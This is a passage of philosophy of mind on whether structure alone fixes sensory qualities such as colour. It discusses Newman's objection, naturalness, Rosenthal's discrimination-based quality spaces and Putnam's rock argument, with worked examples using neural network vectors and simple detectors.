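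The difficulty arises only for a looser version of the condition, which Kleiner illustrates elsewhere. On that version, the structure of experience is whichever structure has the changes in our experience as its symmetries. This fails even in ordinary cases such as the six-hue circle, which its symmetries don't completely characterise. "Is a neighbour of" and "is not a neighbour of" have the same 12 symmetries on the circle, since any rearrangement that keeps all neighbours together also keeps all non-neighbours apart.

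The condition in the appendix, C2‴, can be simplified if we allow changes between any two experiences, as Kleiner does. It then just requires a relation R to hold between exactly the same qualities as some experienced relation. Suppose an experienced relation meets the condition for R. Kleiner proves in Lemma 1 that it must be present whenever someone experiences a pair that R relates. It must also be absent from every other pair, because a change from a related pair to an unrelated one breaks R and so has to remove the experienced relation. Conversely, any experienced relation that holds between exactly the same qualities as R meets the condition.

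This simpler condition also repairs a gap in Kleiner and Ludwig's argument that incompatible structures can't share a counterpart. They assume that incompatible structures always have different symmetries, but the order from lightest to darkest and its reverse are incompatible and have the same symmetries. Their conclusion still follows from the simpler condition, because an experienced relation can't match both orders pair for pair.

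However, the simplification also shows that the solution depends entirely on the word "experienced". Kleiner accepts that his solution may be a version of the distinction between real and fictitious relations, and it could fail in the way Newman described. If anything true of an experience counted as a property of it, then "contains two hues that are neighbours on the wrong ring" would count, and the wrong ring would meet the condition. We have to count only relations that affect what the experience is like. For human colour vision, we can often tell which relations those are, so the condition does exclude the wrong ring, but nobody has stated a general rule for identifying them.

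The condition also leaves open which experienced relation a structure describes. It is a substantial claim that some creature's colours form a ring under an experienced relation, but that relation might be similarity or the way some colours seem to go well together. We can ask people which it is, but with a bat or a language model we would know that the colours form a ring without knowing which relation orders them.

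### What the condition takes for granted

Kleiner's condition resolves the first form of Newman's objection, which concerns descriptions of experience. It also gives integrated information theory's claims about experience some content, since a Φ-structure would describe an experience correctly only if each relation in the structure had a counterpart in the experience.

This requirement can't answer the second form, about which systems have sensory qualities, because C1 already takes the elements to be qualities of experience. For the idle disk or the fruit-sorting machine, we want to know whether the states are qualities of experience at all. People who disagree about whether the machine has experiences will also disagree about whether C1 holds, so neither side can use the condition to persuade the other. Kleiner and Ludwig suggest studying changes in experience by introspection, in the laboratory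 or with the help of a theory of consciousness. All three methods assume that we can already find out something about what the subject experiences.

Anyone who makes the ontic claim that structure is all there is to a quality faces a related problem. They can't explain red by its experienced similarities without saying what makes a similarity an experienced one. If they say that this too depends only on its place among other relations, we can copy those relations onto the disk too. The requirement that the similarity be experienced also fits badly with Rosenthal's view that sensory qualities can occur without consciousness. A person might have unconscious states with the qualities of red and orange, which would still be similar even though the person wouldn't experience the similarity.

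Kleiner also proposes a general version of his condition that doesn't mention experience. It replaces changes from one experience to another with changes from one physically possible world to another, and requires a relation in the world to behave as the mathematical relation does. This would stop us from giving the disk a structure by listing pairs of cells. But a magnetic disk stores data along circular tracks. If we divide one track into six equal arcs, each arc touches only the two beside it. Touching is a relation in the world, and it gives the six arcs the same ring structure as the six hues.

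## Requiring that the similarity relation be natural

The six arcs on the disk's track touch, but the six memory cells are neighbours only because we listed them that way. Some philosophers think this difference is enough to answer Newman. They accept only natural relations, which mark a real similarity or connection in the world, and exclude arbitrary lists of pairs. Newman rejected a restriction like this because he saw nothing that could make one relation more important than another, but Carnap adopted one in the same year.

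### Founded relations and natural properties

Carnap wanted to describe the world as an unlabelled railway map describes a network, without naming the stations or saying what the lines stand for. For most of the *Aufbau*, he still named one relation, similarity between experiences. Late in the book he replaced it with a variable, claiming only that some relation has a certain pattern. As Chalmers explains in *Carnap's Second Aufbau and David Lewis's Aufbau*, Carnap immediately saw that this claim was much too easy to satisfy. He therefore required the relation to be "founded", meaning a natural relation that someone could experience.

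Carnap thought that nobody could define foundedness. But every system of concepts needs it, whatever its subject, so he suggested that it might count as a basic concept of logic. Few people have agreed. Chalmers suspects that the suggestion embarrassed Carnap, since he told readers they could skip the sections containing it. Lewis admired it, however. In *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, MacBride (2021) quotes a 1992 letter in which Lewis called the passage part of the reason he preferred Carnap as a metaphysician.

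Kleiner's condition requires that someone could experience the relation. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, relied on naturalness instead. If every set of things counts as a property, there are far too many properties for any to matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his complaint that "too much structure is no better than none". Lewis thought only some properties make the things that share them resemble one another and give them causal powers. For example, green is more natural than "grue", a property Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then.

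According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who use the word in this way think that green would be more natural than grue even if there had never been any intelligent life. They also think that naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis expected physicists to discover the perfectly natural properties, perhaps including charge. He held that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

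Carnap made naturalness part of his description of the world, whereas Lewis, in his reply to Putnam, made it a condition on what words can refer to. Either version would support Chalmers's suggestion that phenomenal dimensions must correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of experience. A function that assigned arbitrary numbers to the smell of coffee and a toothache would no longer count as a dimension. But redness and blueness are presumably equally natural, so the restriction wouldn't determine which axis represents redness and which represents blueness.

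### What the restriction excludes

Newman's theorem guarantees a set of pairs with the right pattern, but not that a natural relation holds between exactly those pairs. If we say that states have the structure of the colour space only when some natural relation gives it to them, we have to examine the idle disk to find out whether its states have that structure.

One natural relation between the states of two memory cells is that the cells store the same value, but this relation can't produce the hue circle, whatever the cells store. If cell 1 matches cell 2 and cell 2 matches cell 3, then cell 1 matches cell 3, but red is next to orange and orange is next to yellow without red being next to yellow. The relation of storing different values doesn't work either. If cell 1 differs from cell 2, cell 2 from cell 3 and cell 3 from cell 4, then cell 1 must differ from cell 4, because each cell stores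 one of only two values. But red and green, the first and fourth hues, are not neighbours.

But a disk has other natural relations, including touching and distance. Touching gives six arcs of a track the structure of the hue circle, and distance can give a block of wood the structure of the full colour space. Colour space has three dimensions, and the distances between colours fit into ordinary space at least roughly, so someone could carve the wood until distances between its points matched distances between colours. Hardly any relation is more natural than distance, so the carved wood would meet the requirement. Even an uncarved block contains a region of the right shape, though we could exclude that region by also requiring the elements to form a natural group.

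With the naturalness requirement, the account is not quite trivial, because six pebbles in a row don't form a ring under distance. But the condition is still far too liberal, because a wooden model can meet it. The structuralist will want to add that the elements must be states of a system and that the relation must be similarity between those states, not just any natural relation.

Lewis's account, on which a relation is more natural the shorter its definition, causes a further problem. Suppose that our six cells lie in a row. The relation "next to each other or at opposite ends of the row" has a short definition and gives the cells the structure of the hue circle. Similarity between two patterns of brain activity has a much longer definition, because we would first have to define neurons and their impulses in terms of physics. So on Lewis's account, the relation on the disk may be more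 natural than similarity between brain states. Sider has raised a related worry, that ordinary properties such as green may have only infinitely long definitions, in which case green and grue would be equally unnatural. A structuralist who wants to count similarity between brain states and exclude the relation on the disk therefore needs a better measure of naturalness.

### Similar in what respect?

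Goodman argued that similarity explains very little, because any two things are similar in some respect. If every set of hues counts as a property, for example, there are 64 properties for the six hues. Red and orange share 16 of these, because a set that contains both can include or leave out each of the other four hues (2⁴ = 16). Red and green also share 16, as do any other two hues. So if all properties count equally, no two hues are more alike than any other two.

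Lewis answers by counting only natural properties, or by giving them more weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a precise version that measures how dissimilar two things are by adding up the naturalness of every property that only one of them has. This gives odd results for things that differ by degrees. For example, three triangles might have sides of 1, 1 and 1 metre, of 1, 1 and 1.01 metres, and of 1, 1 and 1.1 metres. Only the first is equilateral, and being equilateral is a very natural property, so the first may count as less like the second than the second is like the third, although the first two look almost identical.

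The same thing could happen with colours. A pure yellow is neither reddish nor greenish, and this seems a more natural property than having some particular small amount of red. If so, a very slightly reddish yellow could turn out to be more like a clearly orange colour than like pure yellow. A quality space built this way would have a gap around each unique hue that doesn't match how the colours look.

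We could avoid this by treating colour similarity as a natural relation that isn't constructed from shared properties. But then we need another way to find out which states of a brain or machine stand in that relation. Another problem is that "more similar" means different things in different contexts. Two people may be alike in character but not in build, and neither comparison is the uniquely correct one. Likewise, a painter may group colours by lightness and a botanist by hue.

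Goodman went further and denied that any relation is natural in itself. MacBride quotes his claim that "there is no such thing as the structure of the world" for a description to fit. Goodman thought that when we call a property natural, we mean only that we are used to classifying things by it, and that our habits change with our needs. Lewis replied that the difference between green and grue is common sense, and that we can be surer of it than of any philosophical argument against it. He admitted that he had no full account of what makes a property gerrymandered, but thought we can recognize gerrymandered properties without one, just as we can tell cats from dogs without a theory of cats.

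This reply seems right for green and grue. It is less helpful for choosing between similarity in hue and similarity in lightness, because common sense accepts both. Goodman's view isn't an attractive alternative for structuralists, though, because if the natural relations were just the ones people habitually use, whether a bat had sensory qualities would depend on human habits of classification.

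### Is the account still structural?

The most direct objection to requiring naturalness is that it brings in something besides structure. Carnap replied that naturalness is part of logic, but Chalmers thinks structuralists can concede that it isn't. He counts it as structural in a broad sense that goes beyond logic, because a description that mentions only natural relations is still quite objective and doesn't name any particular quality. He thinks everyone needs at least one notion from outside logic to answer Newman.

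This is a reasonable use of the word "structural", but it means giving up the claim that the pattern alone makes a quality what it is, because a list of pairs can have the same pattern as a natural relation. Lewis didn't think that structure was sufficient even when naturalness was added. He believed that a different natural property could have played the role that mass plays in our world, and that we couldn't learn from any description which of them actually plays it. Similarly, if we know only that some natural relation orders six states in a ring, we don't know whether the relation is touching or similarity of hue.

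Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, tested restricting the relations to natural, intrinsic, qualitative, contingent or causal ones. According to Frigg and Votsis (2011), Melia and Saatsi found none of these restrictions convincing. They doubted the restriction to natural relations partly because scientists' views about what is natural may change radically. For example, physicists once explained heat engines by the flow of a fluid called caloric, but later decided that caloric did not exist.

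This matters most to people who turned to structure because they wanted beliefs that would survive scientific revolutions. If we are asking which systems have sensory qualities, a change of scientific opinion shows only that we may have been wrong about some of them. Still, we may well be wrong now. Lyre lists several codes that neurons might use, including the rate and timing of their impulses. Two brain states could be alike in rate but very different in timing, so we can't say how similar they are without deciding which matters.

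Melia and Saatsi prefer to strengthen the language of scientific theories with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" and "lawfully correlated with". The theorem provides sets of pairs but no laws connecting them. Frigg and Votsis object that Melia and Saatsi would have to leave these phrases unexplained, and that it isn't clear how they would justify doing so. The proposal may also still need naturalness, because whenever a law connects two natural properties, it also connects many gerrymandered ones. For instance, if all copper conducts electricity, then all copper observed on a Tuesday either conducts electricity or is a teapot.

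Stathis Psillos, another philosopher of science, argued that we can't distinguish natural relations from unnatural ones unless we know more about them than their structure. If he is right, anyone who makes the epistemic claim that we can know only structure can't use naturalness to answer Newman. The ontic claim about sensory qualities is less vulnerable, because whether a relation is natural doesn't depend on how we find out. A structuralist about colour can also accept that we know many things about neurons besides their structure. But Psillos's point does show that we can't apply the requirement to a diagram of a system's states without knowing what the lines in the diagram stand for.

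Kleiner has a more basic objection. He thinks that calling a set of pairs natural assumes that the world already contains mathematical relations. He finds this especially doubtful for experience, which doesn't feel like a space with distances. In his view, mathematics describes experiences but isn't part of what they are like. We could avoid the assumption by requiring only that some natural property correspond to the mathematical relation, but Kleiner thinks this amounts to his condition C2′, which failed because the corresponding property could be any property at all.

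However, we can state the requirement without this assumption. Certain pairs of people are holding hands, and we can compare those pairs with the pairs in a mathematical structure, even though holding hands isn't a mathematical object. The requirement is then that some natural relation holds between exactly the pairs that the structure specifies. This is much stronger than C2′, since it excludes a natural relation with the wrong pattern. It has the same form as the simplified version of Kleiner's own final condition, with "natural" in place of "experienced", so either both conditions wrongly assume that the world is mathematical or neither does.

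Neither condition specifies which relation it is about, but naturalness has the advantage that we can ask whether a relation between a machine's states is natural without first deciding whether the machine has experiences.

### Lyre on space and time

Lyre names the natural relations he relies on, which are relations in space and time, so he doesn't have to say what makes relations natural in general. Like Russell in his letter to Newman, he thinks we are directly acquainted with some of these relations.

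Lyre's explanation starts with the sense organs, which turn light, pressure and chemicals into nerve impulses. The impulses therefore don't reveal what the stimulus was like in itself. But neurons exist in space and time, just as stimuli do. If something touches a person's arm in one place and then in another, impulses travel along different nerve fibres, one after the other. Lyre concludes that the separation and order of the touches carry over into the nervous system. The same is true of two flashes of light that reach different parts of the retina.

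This is more convincing for time than for space. The first touch produces the first impulse, apart from small differences in delay. But separate fibres need not be as far apart as the places they come from, and an impulse carries no information about where its fibre began. The brain may have to learn the skin's layout by tracking which fibres tend to be active together, or how their activity changes when the body moves.

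Lyre is also answering a different question from the one about the disk, namely how brain states can represent the outside world when the brain receives only impulses. Kleiner accordingly describes the proposal as being about what an individual subject can know or represent, not about what makes structural claims in science informative. A subject might know a great deal about the layout of its surroundings without this settling which of its brain states has the quality of red.

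Colour and smell are difficult for Lyre even on his own question, because red isn't to the left of orange and the smell of lemons doesn't come before the smell of oranges. Lyre accepts that the light reaching the retina and the chemicals reaching the tongue have no direct link to space and time, but he thinks that the overlap between the senses supplies an indirect one. We can see that a surface in the sun is black and feel that it is hot. We can feel a sugar cube on the tongue while tasting its sweetness, and feel a deep bass note in the stomach while hearing it. Strong pressure on the eye produces cloudy visual impressions. Lyre argues that such overlaps extend the connection with space and time to the whole nervous system.

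These overlaps can show that a colour and a texture belong to the same object, because they occur in the same place at the same time. The overlaps reveal much less about similarity. If a lemon and a lime are side by side on a table, their positions don't determine whether their colours or smells are alike. Temperature helps a little, since dark surfaces get hotter in the sun than light ones, but it isn't obvious that any correlation of this kind would put orange between red and yellow.

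A structuralist could look for spatial relations inside the brain instead. Lyre expects the structure of experience to mirror the structure of maps in the brain, and in some of these maps, neurons that respond to similar features lie close together. Perhaps the similarity between red and orange is the distance between two groups of neurons. But distance is also the relation that gave the wooden block the structure of colour space. And if a surgeon could move one group of neurons a centimetre away without changing its connections or the timing of its impulses, the person would still say that red looks like orange and would sort colours as before. Unless we have reason to think the experience would change anyway, distance doesn't seem to be what makes the colours similar.

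### Three measures for one network

In an artificial neural network, it is harder still to say which relation is the natural one. Such a network consists of simple units, each of which has a level of activity that depends on the units feeding into it. We can write the state of a group of units as an activation vector, a list with one number for each unit. Suppose that the fruit-sorting machine contains a network in which two units respond to colour:

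- red produces the vector (4, 2);
- orange produces (2, 5);
- yellow produces (12, 5).

One way to compare two states is by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between their points. For red and orange this is √((4 − 2)² + (2 − 5)²) = √13, or about 3.61.

Another common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths. We multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. For red and orange this gives (4 × 2 + 2 × 5) / (√20 × √29), or about 0.747. The highest possible value, 1, means the vectors point in the same direction.

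We can also measure the first unit's activity on a different scale. If we divide it by 10, the vectors become (0.4, 2), (0.2, 5) and (1.2, 5), and we can recalculate the Euclidean distances.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 3.61 | 0.747 | 3.01 |
| Red and yellow | 8.54 | 0.998 | 3.10 |
| Orange and yellow | 10.00 | 0.700 | 1.00 |

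Red and orange are the most similar pair by Euclidean distance, red and yellow by cosine similarity, and orange and yellow by distance after rescaling. The network's three states are the same in each case. Each measure follows a short general rule, so none is an arbitrary list of pairs.

We can build the rescaling into the network without changing what the network does. Suppose each unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we divide everything that feeds into the first unit by 10, its activity falls to a tenth. If we then multiply the strength of its outgoing connections by 10, the rest of the network receives the same signals as before. The new network sorts every piece of fruit as the old one did, but its ordinary Euclidean distances are those in the last column.

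This makes it hard to choose a measure by how simple its definition is. Plain Euclidean distance is simpler than a version with an extra factor of 10, but each of the two networks has its own plain Euclidean distance. Preferring one would be like claiming that the kilogram is a more natural unit than the pound.

Physics doesn't settle the question either. A computer stores numbers as patterns of 0s and 1s, and close numbers can have very different patterns. In a four-digit code, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, which differ in every digit, whereas 0 is 0000 and differs from 8 in only one. If we compared the machine's states by the physical condition of its memory cells, we might get a fourth ranking that matched none of the others. Even to count 7 and 8 as close, we have to consider what the machine does with the numbers.

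We could choose the measure that agrees best with human judgments. People find red and yellow the least alike of the three pairs, because orange lies between them, and only the distance after rescaling gives this result. But we would then have chosen the measure for its agreement with human judgments, so we couldn't use that agreement as evidence that the machine's states are related as our colour qualities are.

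Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they compare patterns of brain activity. Some neurons are much more active than others, and researchers have to decide whether to adjust for this. In the fruit-sorting machine, our choice of scale for the units affects neither how later processing uses their activity nor which colours the machine can tell apart.

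## Anchoring similarity in the power to discriminate stimuli

The original and rescaled networks in the fruit-sorting machine have different distances between their internal states, but they can tell the same colours apart. Rosenthal builds quality spaces from the stimuli that a perceiver can tell apart, so on his account the two networks have the same quality space. His account therefore doesn't require deciding which measure of distance between internal states is the natural one.

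### From stimuli to qualities

His construction has five steps:

1. Present one perceiver with pairs of stimuli, and record which pairs the perceiver can tell apart.
2. Find the pairs that are just noticeably different. The perceiver can tell these stimuli apart, but would not be able to if they were physically any closer.
3. Start from any stimulus and work outwards, one just noticeable difference at a time, adding a dimension whenever the new stimuli don't fit into the existing ones. Stop where a further change would make the stimulus imperceptible.
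4. Treat the result as a map of all the stimuli of this kind that the perceiver can discriminate.
5. Infer that the perceiver has a sensory quality for each location on the map, and that the qualities have the same arrangement as the locations.

Perceivers' responses vary from trial to trial, so tests of discrimination are statistical. Two stimuli count as different if the perceiver indicates a difference on a large enough proportion of trials, sometimes 50% and sometimes more. The perceiver need not be conscious of the difference, since a correct guess counts. Mixtures of light that look exactly alike share a location on the map, however much they differ physically.

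Mapping the whole of colour vision this way would take far too long. Rosenthal offers the procedure as an account of what a quality space represents, and he allows researchers to use quicker methods in practice.

Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, call the step from discrimination to sensory qualities an inference to the best explanation. A creature that can tell two properties apart must be capable of two different types of state, one for each property. When we perceive consciously, these states differ in quality. Young and colleagues therefore identify sensory qualities with whatever psychological properties enable a creature to discriminate, consciously or not.

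### Five lights

Suppose we test a detector on five lights, A to E. The detector is a closed box that buzzes when it detects a difference between one light and the next. We test every pair many times in both orders and record whether the detector distinguishes them.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **B** | | No | Yes | Yes |
| **C** | | | No | Yes |
| **D** | | | | No |

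The detector can't distinguish A from B or B from C, but it can distinguish A from C, so B belongs between A and C. By the same reasoning, C belongs between B and D, and D between C and E. The ten pairwise results are therefore enough to put the five lights in order, though not to settle which end comes first. This goes against Lyre's objection to Rosenthal that pairwise discriminations can't put experiences in order.

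Lights A and C are just noticeably different, because the detector would stay silent if we replaced either with B. C and E are also just noticeably different, so A is two steps from E. Rosenthal measures similarity by counting such steps.

The example also shows that we can't assign the same quality to any two lights that the detector confuses. A would then share a quality with B, and B with C, so A and C would have the same quality even though the detector can tell them apart. Rosenthal accepts that the groups of stimuli a perceiver confuses can overlap. He therefore represents qualities by small regions instead of points and lets them overlap too.

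If we link each pair of lights that the detector fails to separate, the lights form the row A, B, C, D, E. Each of the ten pairs has two possible results, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tables. Sixty of them would put the lights in a single row in some order, and only one gives this row. A single different result would have made the claim false. For example, if the detector had also failed to separate A from E, the lights would have formed a ring.

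By contrast, Newman's theorem guarantees that the lights form a row under some relation, whichever table we get. We asked about one particular relation, and we fixed it by choosing a test before we knew what pattern it would produce. The timing isn't essential, as long as each entry in the table depends on what the detector does and not on the pattern we want.

The unplugged disk fails the test because it doesn't respond to light, so it separates none of the ten pairs. Listing some pairs and calling them the disk's discriminations would only change what the word "discrimination" means.

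### Neighbours and senses

Rosenthal thinks each quality depends only on its close neighbours. The quality that goes with C is whatever enables the perceiver to tell C from stimuli that barely differ from it. On a holistic view like Clark's, every quality depends on all the others, so if the detector stopped responding to E, all its qualities would change. On Rosenthal's view, the quality that goes with A would stay the same, because only C, of the five lights, is just noticeably different from A. He can therefore deny that colour-blind people must differ from others in all their colour qualities.

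This works only because he mentions the stimuli. In a row of a hundred lights, every light that isn't near an end has one just noticeably different neighbour on each side. If we described a light's neighbours without saying which lights they were, the description would fit nearly all of the hundred. Clark doesn't mention stimuli, so he needs the whole space to identify a quality.

Rosenthal uses the same tests to separate the senses. Two stimuli are just noticeably different only if the perceiver would confuse them were they any more alike. However we adjust a light and a sound, nobody will mistake one for the other, so no chain of just noticeable differences leads from colours to sounds. Spatial perception needs separate tests for each sense, because we see shapes by the boundaries between colours and feel them by differences in pressure and texture. Rosenthal thinks we learn very early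 in life to match the shapes and places we see with those we feel.

There may be exceptions. People can both hear and feel a very deep note, and if we lowered it gradually until they could only feel it, a chain of just noticeable differences might lead from hearing to touch.

### Similarity among the qualities themselves

Clark also starts with discriminations, but he treats them only as evidence for how the qualities are ordered. He would derive his definitions from a Ramsey sentence for the whole structure, which mentions no stimuli. He escapes Newman's objection by specifying that the relation is qualitative similarity, which he thinks we can sense without having to describe it. But this doesn't tell us which states of a machine are similar in this way.

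Rosenthal objects that judgments about our own qualities are unreliable. Experimenters can't be sure that the same stimulus produces the same quality each time it is presented. People are also slower and less accurate when they match colours by how they appear than when they match the colours of the objects themselves. And although orange is clearly more like red than like green, it is unclear whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

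For animals, Clark suggests a method of W. V. Quine's. We train an animal to respond to one stimulus. If it also responds to a second but not to a third, the first is more similar to the second than to the third. Rosenthal replies that we would probably get very different results depending on which response we trained. We can avoid this problem by training animals to show whether they can tell two stimuli apart.

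Clark excluded stimuli because the same stimulus can look different to different people, or to one person as their eyes adapt. Whether two colours match also depends on the lighting, the surroundings, the viewing angle and the size of the samples. In a 1948 experiment, Hans Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen and surrounded it with a ring of light. He could make the disc look many different shades of grey by changing only the brightness of the ring.

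Rosenthal can accept all this, because he wants to list the qualities a perceiver can have, not predict which one a stimulus will produce on a given occasion. He can keep the conditions constant while making the list. A grey banana may look slightly yellow because we expect bananas to be yellow, but tests with yellow stimuli will already have added that quality to the list.

### Putnam's rock

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam made an argument about computation that resembles Newman's about structure. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. One of the simplest has two states, "on" and "off", and alternates between them. Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements this automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, applies the argument to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

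1. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings are always changing it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Let "on" mean being in any of the states that the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes.
3. Let "off" mean being in any of the states that it passes through in the second, fourth and sixth minutes.
4. The rock then alternates between "on" and "off", just as the automaton does.

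We can match the rock in the same way with any other finite automaton that takes no inputs. If having a mind is just a matter of implementing the right automaton, as many people in artificial intelligence have thought, this suggests that rocks have minds.

Chalmers replies that an implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that don't arise. Whenever the rock is "on", it would have to turn "off" next, even if its surroundings had been different. It would also need a counterpart for every state of the automaton, including any that the automaton doesn't enter on this occasion. Putnam's argument doesn't show that the rock meets either condition.

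To discriminate the five lights, a system must likewise be able to respond correctly to whichever pair comes next, so a single run of correct responses isn't enough. Suppose we test the pairs in the order AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE. A music box with no light sensor could produce the whole table if it happened to play silence, three buzzes, silence, two buzzes, silence, one buzz and silence. But it would get many of the pairs wrong if we shuffled them.

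*Caio Petroncini's Shortform* instead traces the problem to when states are assigned their meanings. Engineers decide which voltages in a computer count as 0 and 1 before any program runs, whereas we can't say which states of the rock count as "on" until we know what it has done. Choosing a test for the lights differs in the same way from drawing up a list of pairs to fit a pattern.

Chalmers's conditions are easier to meet than they look. He shows that a system can implement every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock, which runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever we set it.

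Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but they raise a similar problem. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number, while another computes whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of past inputs to the first machine, it meets the conditions for implementing the second.

Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several parts, and requires each part to correspond to a separate region of the system. Some systems could still meet this condition without the right organisation, but they would soon become impossibly large. With three parts, such a system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

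Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) rejects the appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances. He argues that over a limited time any open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a particular program on a particular input, and concludes that we can't explain experiences by their function. Someone might similarly object to Rosenthal that the quality of red can't depend on absent stimuli. Rosenthal could answer that the power to discriminate is a fact about the perceiver's present condition, just as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks a quality depends only on what is happening at the time.

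### Opening the box

Suppose the detector contains a photodiode, a component that passes more current when more light falls on it. A simple circuit stores the reading for one light, compares it with the reading for the next, and sounds a buzzer if they differ by at least two units. Lights A to E produce readings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If being able to discriminate stimuli is enough for having sensory qualities, this device has some qualities of brightness.

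The detector shows that a condition for having sensory qualities can be too liberal without being trivial. It is trivial to require that a system's states have the structure of colour space under some relation or other, because any collection of enough states does. Disks and rocks can't discriminate five lights, so requiring that ability isn't trivial, but it is still too liberal if some systems that have it are too simple to plausibly have sensory qualities. No theorem shows that a condition is too liberal, so we have to judge whether it is plausible that something like a photodiode has sensory qualities. A theorist who accepts that it does can reject the objection.

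A single photodiode can't have anything like our colour qualities, and Clark explains why in discussing the cones in the eye. The cones that respond best to light of 430 nanometres respond in the same way to more intense light of 480 nanometres, so one type of cone can't distinguish a change of wavelength from a change of intensity. The eye has to compare the responses of several types. But a digital camera also has sensors with three different sensitivities, so requiring a three-dimensional space wouldn't exclude a camera connected to a simple circuit that compares their outputs.

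Rosenthal himself describes people who make perceptual decisions as functioning "somewhat like measuring devices". His easiest reply, as with the fruit-sorting machine, would be to accept that the photodiode has sensory qualities without being conscious of them, though many people would still find this hard to believe.

He could instead say that sensory qualities are mental and that a photodiode has no mind. But this would weaken his argument that unconscious discrimination in people must involve sensory qualities rather than only nonmental processing. A mindless photodiode would discriminate lights by nonmental processing alone, so discrimination wouldn't always require sensory qualities.

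Rosenthal also relies on an experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues as evidence that people have unconscious qualities. A coloured surface that people didn't consciously see affected how they perceived a second surface that they did see, when the two matched in colour. He concludes that the unconscious state and the conscious state had the same quality. We can't do this experiment with a photodiode, because it presumably has no conscious states to compare. Rosenthal therefore has a reason to attribute unconscious qualities to people and not to photodiodes, but it depends on a link with consciousness and not on discrimination alone.

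### Perceiving and merely responding

Litmus paper turns red in acid and blue in alkali, so in one sense it discriminates between them. We could exclude it by requiring the discrimination to be perceptual, but then we would need to say what perception is. If perceiving means discriminating by means of sensory qualities, the account relies on the very qualities it is meant to explain.

In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal hold that all perceiving consists in distinguishing one thing from others. This avoids the circularity because they explain perception in terms of discrimination, not vice versa. But if any kind of distinguishing counts, their account is even more liberal, because it counts litmus paper as well as photodiodes as perceiving.

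Berger and Rosenthal discuss a similar objection. The philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perceiving from merely registering information, as the retina does, for example. Someone might therefore say that what Berger and Rosenthal call sensory qualities are more like states of the retina than like perceptions. They answer that a quality can be accurate or inaccurate. The quality of red is accurate only if something red produced it.

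Requiring that sensory states can be inaccurate doesn't exclude the photodiode, because heat can produce a small current in the dark, and that current is an inaccurate measure of light. Berger and Rosenthal add that qualities interact with concepts in ways that resemble inference. The photodiode's readings don't, but this requirement goes beyond the power to discriminate, because it concerns how a mind uses its qualities.

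### Which state has the quality?

Even if we agree that a system has sensory qualities, we can't tell which of its states have them just from knowing what it can discriminate. In the detector, each light corresponds to a different current and a different stored reading. Clark thinks something similar must be true of any perceiver. Every stage between the sense organ and the response has to preserve the differences the perceiver responds to, because later stages can't recover a difference that an earlier one has lost. The states of the retina, the optic nerve and several parts of the cortex could therefore all fit the results of a discrimination test.

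Young and colleagues think the mechanism of perception doesn't determine which qualities a perceiver has. On the standard theory of colour vision, a channel in the optic nerve can signal red or green but not both at once, so nobody should be able to see a reddish green. But in some experiments, people reported seeing reddish green when a device kept the image of adjacent red and green stripes fixed on the retina. Young and colleagues explain that the cortex fills in the missing information at a later stage than the optic nerve.

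This is evidence that the quality belongs to some later stage, but it comes from what people said they saw, not from a test of what they could tell apart. Rosenthal can reasonably treat the location of a quality as a separate empirical question. But it's hard to know how we would answer that question for a machine that can't report what it sees.

### The same discriminations by different means

We could replace the detector's comparing circuit with a stored list of the pairs of readings that should make it buzz, and the table of results would be the same. Young and colleagues hold that qualities depend on the discriminations a perceptual system makes possible, whatever its mechanism, so they would presumably attribute the same qualities to both versions, if they attributed any. Rosenthal thinks that qualities are properties of internal states that help to explain behaviour, so he isn't a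 behaviourist. But he identifies each quality only by what it enables a perceiver to tell apart, so he has to accept that very different mechanisms can have the same qualities.

A more serious difficulty is that a system can discriminate stimuli without having a separate state for each of them. Suppose we use a pan balance to compare weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and friction keeps it level unless the two sides differ by at least two units. The balance gives the same table as the detector. But its pointer has only three positions, and it tilts the same way when 3 outweighs 1 as when 5 outweighs 3, so no position corresponds to a particular weight. If vision sometimes responds directly to the difference between two adjacent colours in this way, we can't infer that there is a quality for every colour someone can discriminate.

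Rosenthal could reply that people can also compare a colour with one they saw earlier, which they couldn't do unless the earlier colour had left some state behind. This is a good reason to think there are some states for individual stimuli, but there may be far fewer of them than people's ability to discriminate suggests. According to *Just noticeable differences*, people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but can discriminate many thousands. Perhaps they have thousands of qualities but can't remember them precisely enough to identify them, or they have fewer than it seems.

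For colour, Rosenthal cites an experiment by Diana Raffman. She showed people pairs of patches whose wavelengths increased in steps too small to notice. When they judged two patches to be the same, they had to adjust the colour of a disc to match them. Their settings roughly tracked the changes in wavelength, which suggests that they registered differences they couldn't consciously detect.

Still, people can do this task by adjusting the disc until they see no difference between it and the patches, much as we could level a balance by adding weights to one side. Raffman's results are therefore good evidence for very fine discrimination, but much weaker evidence for a separate quality at every step.

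### Is the account still structural?

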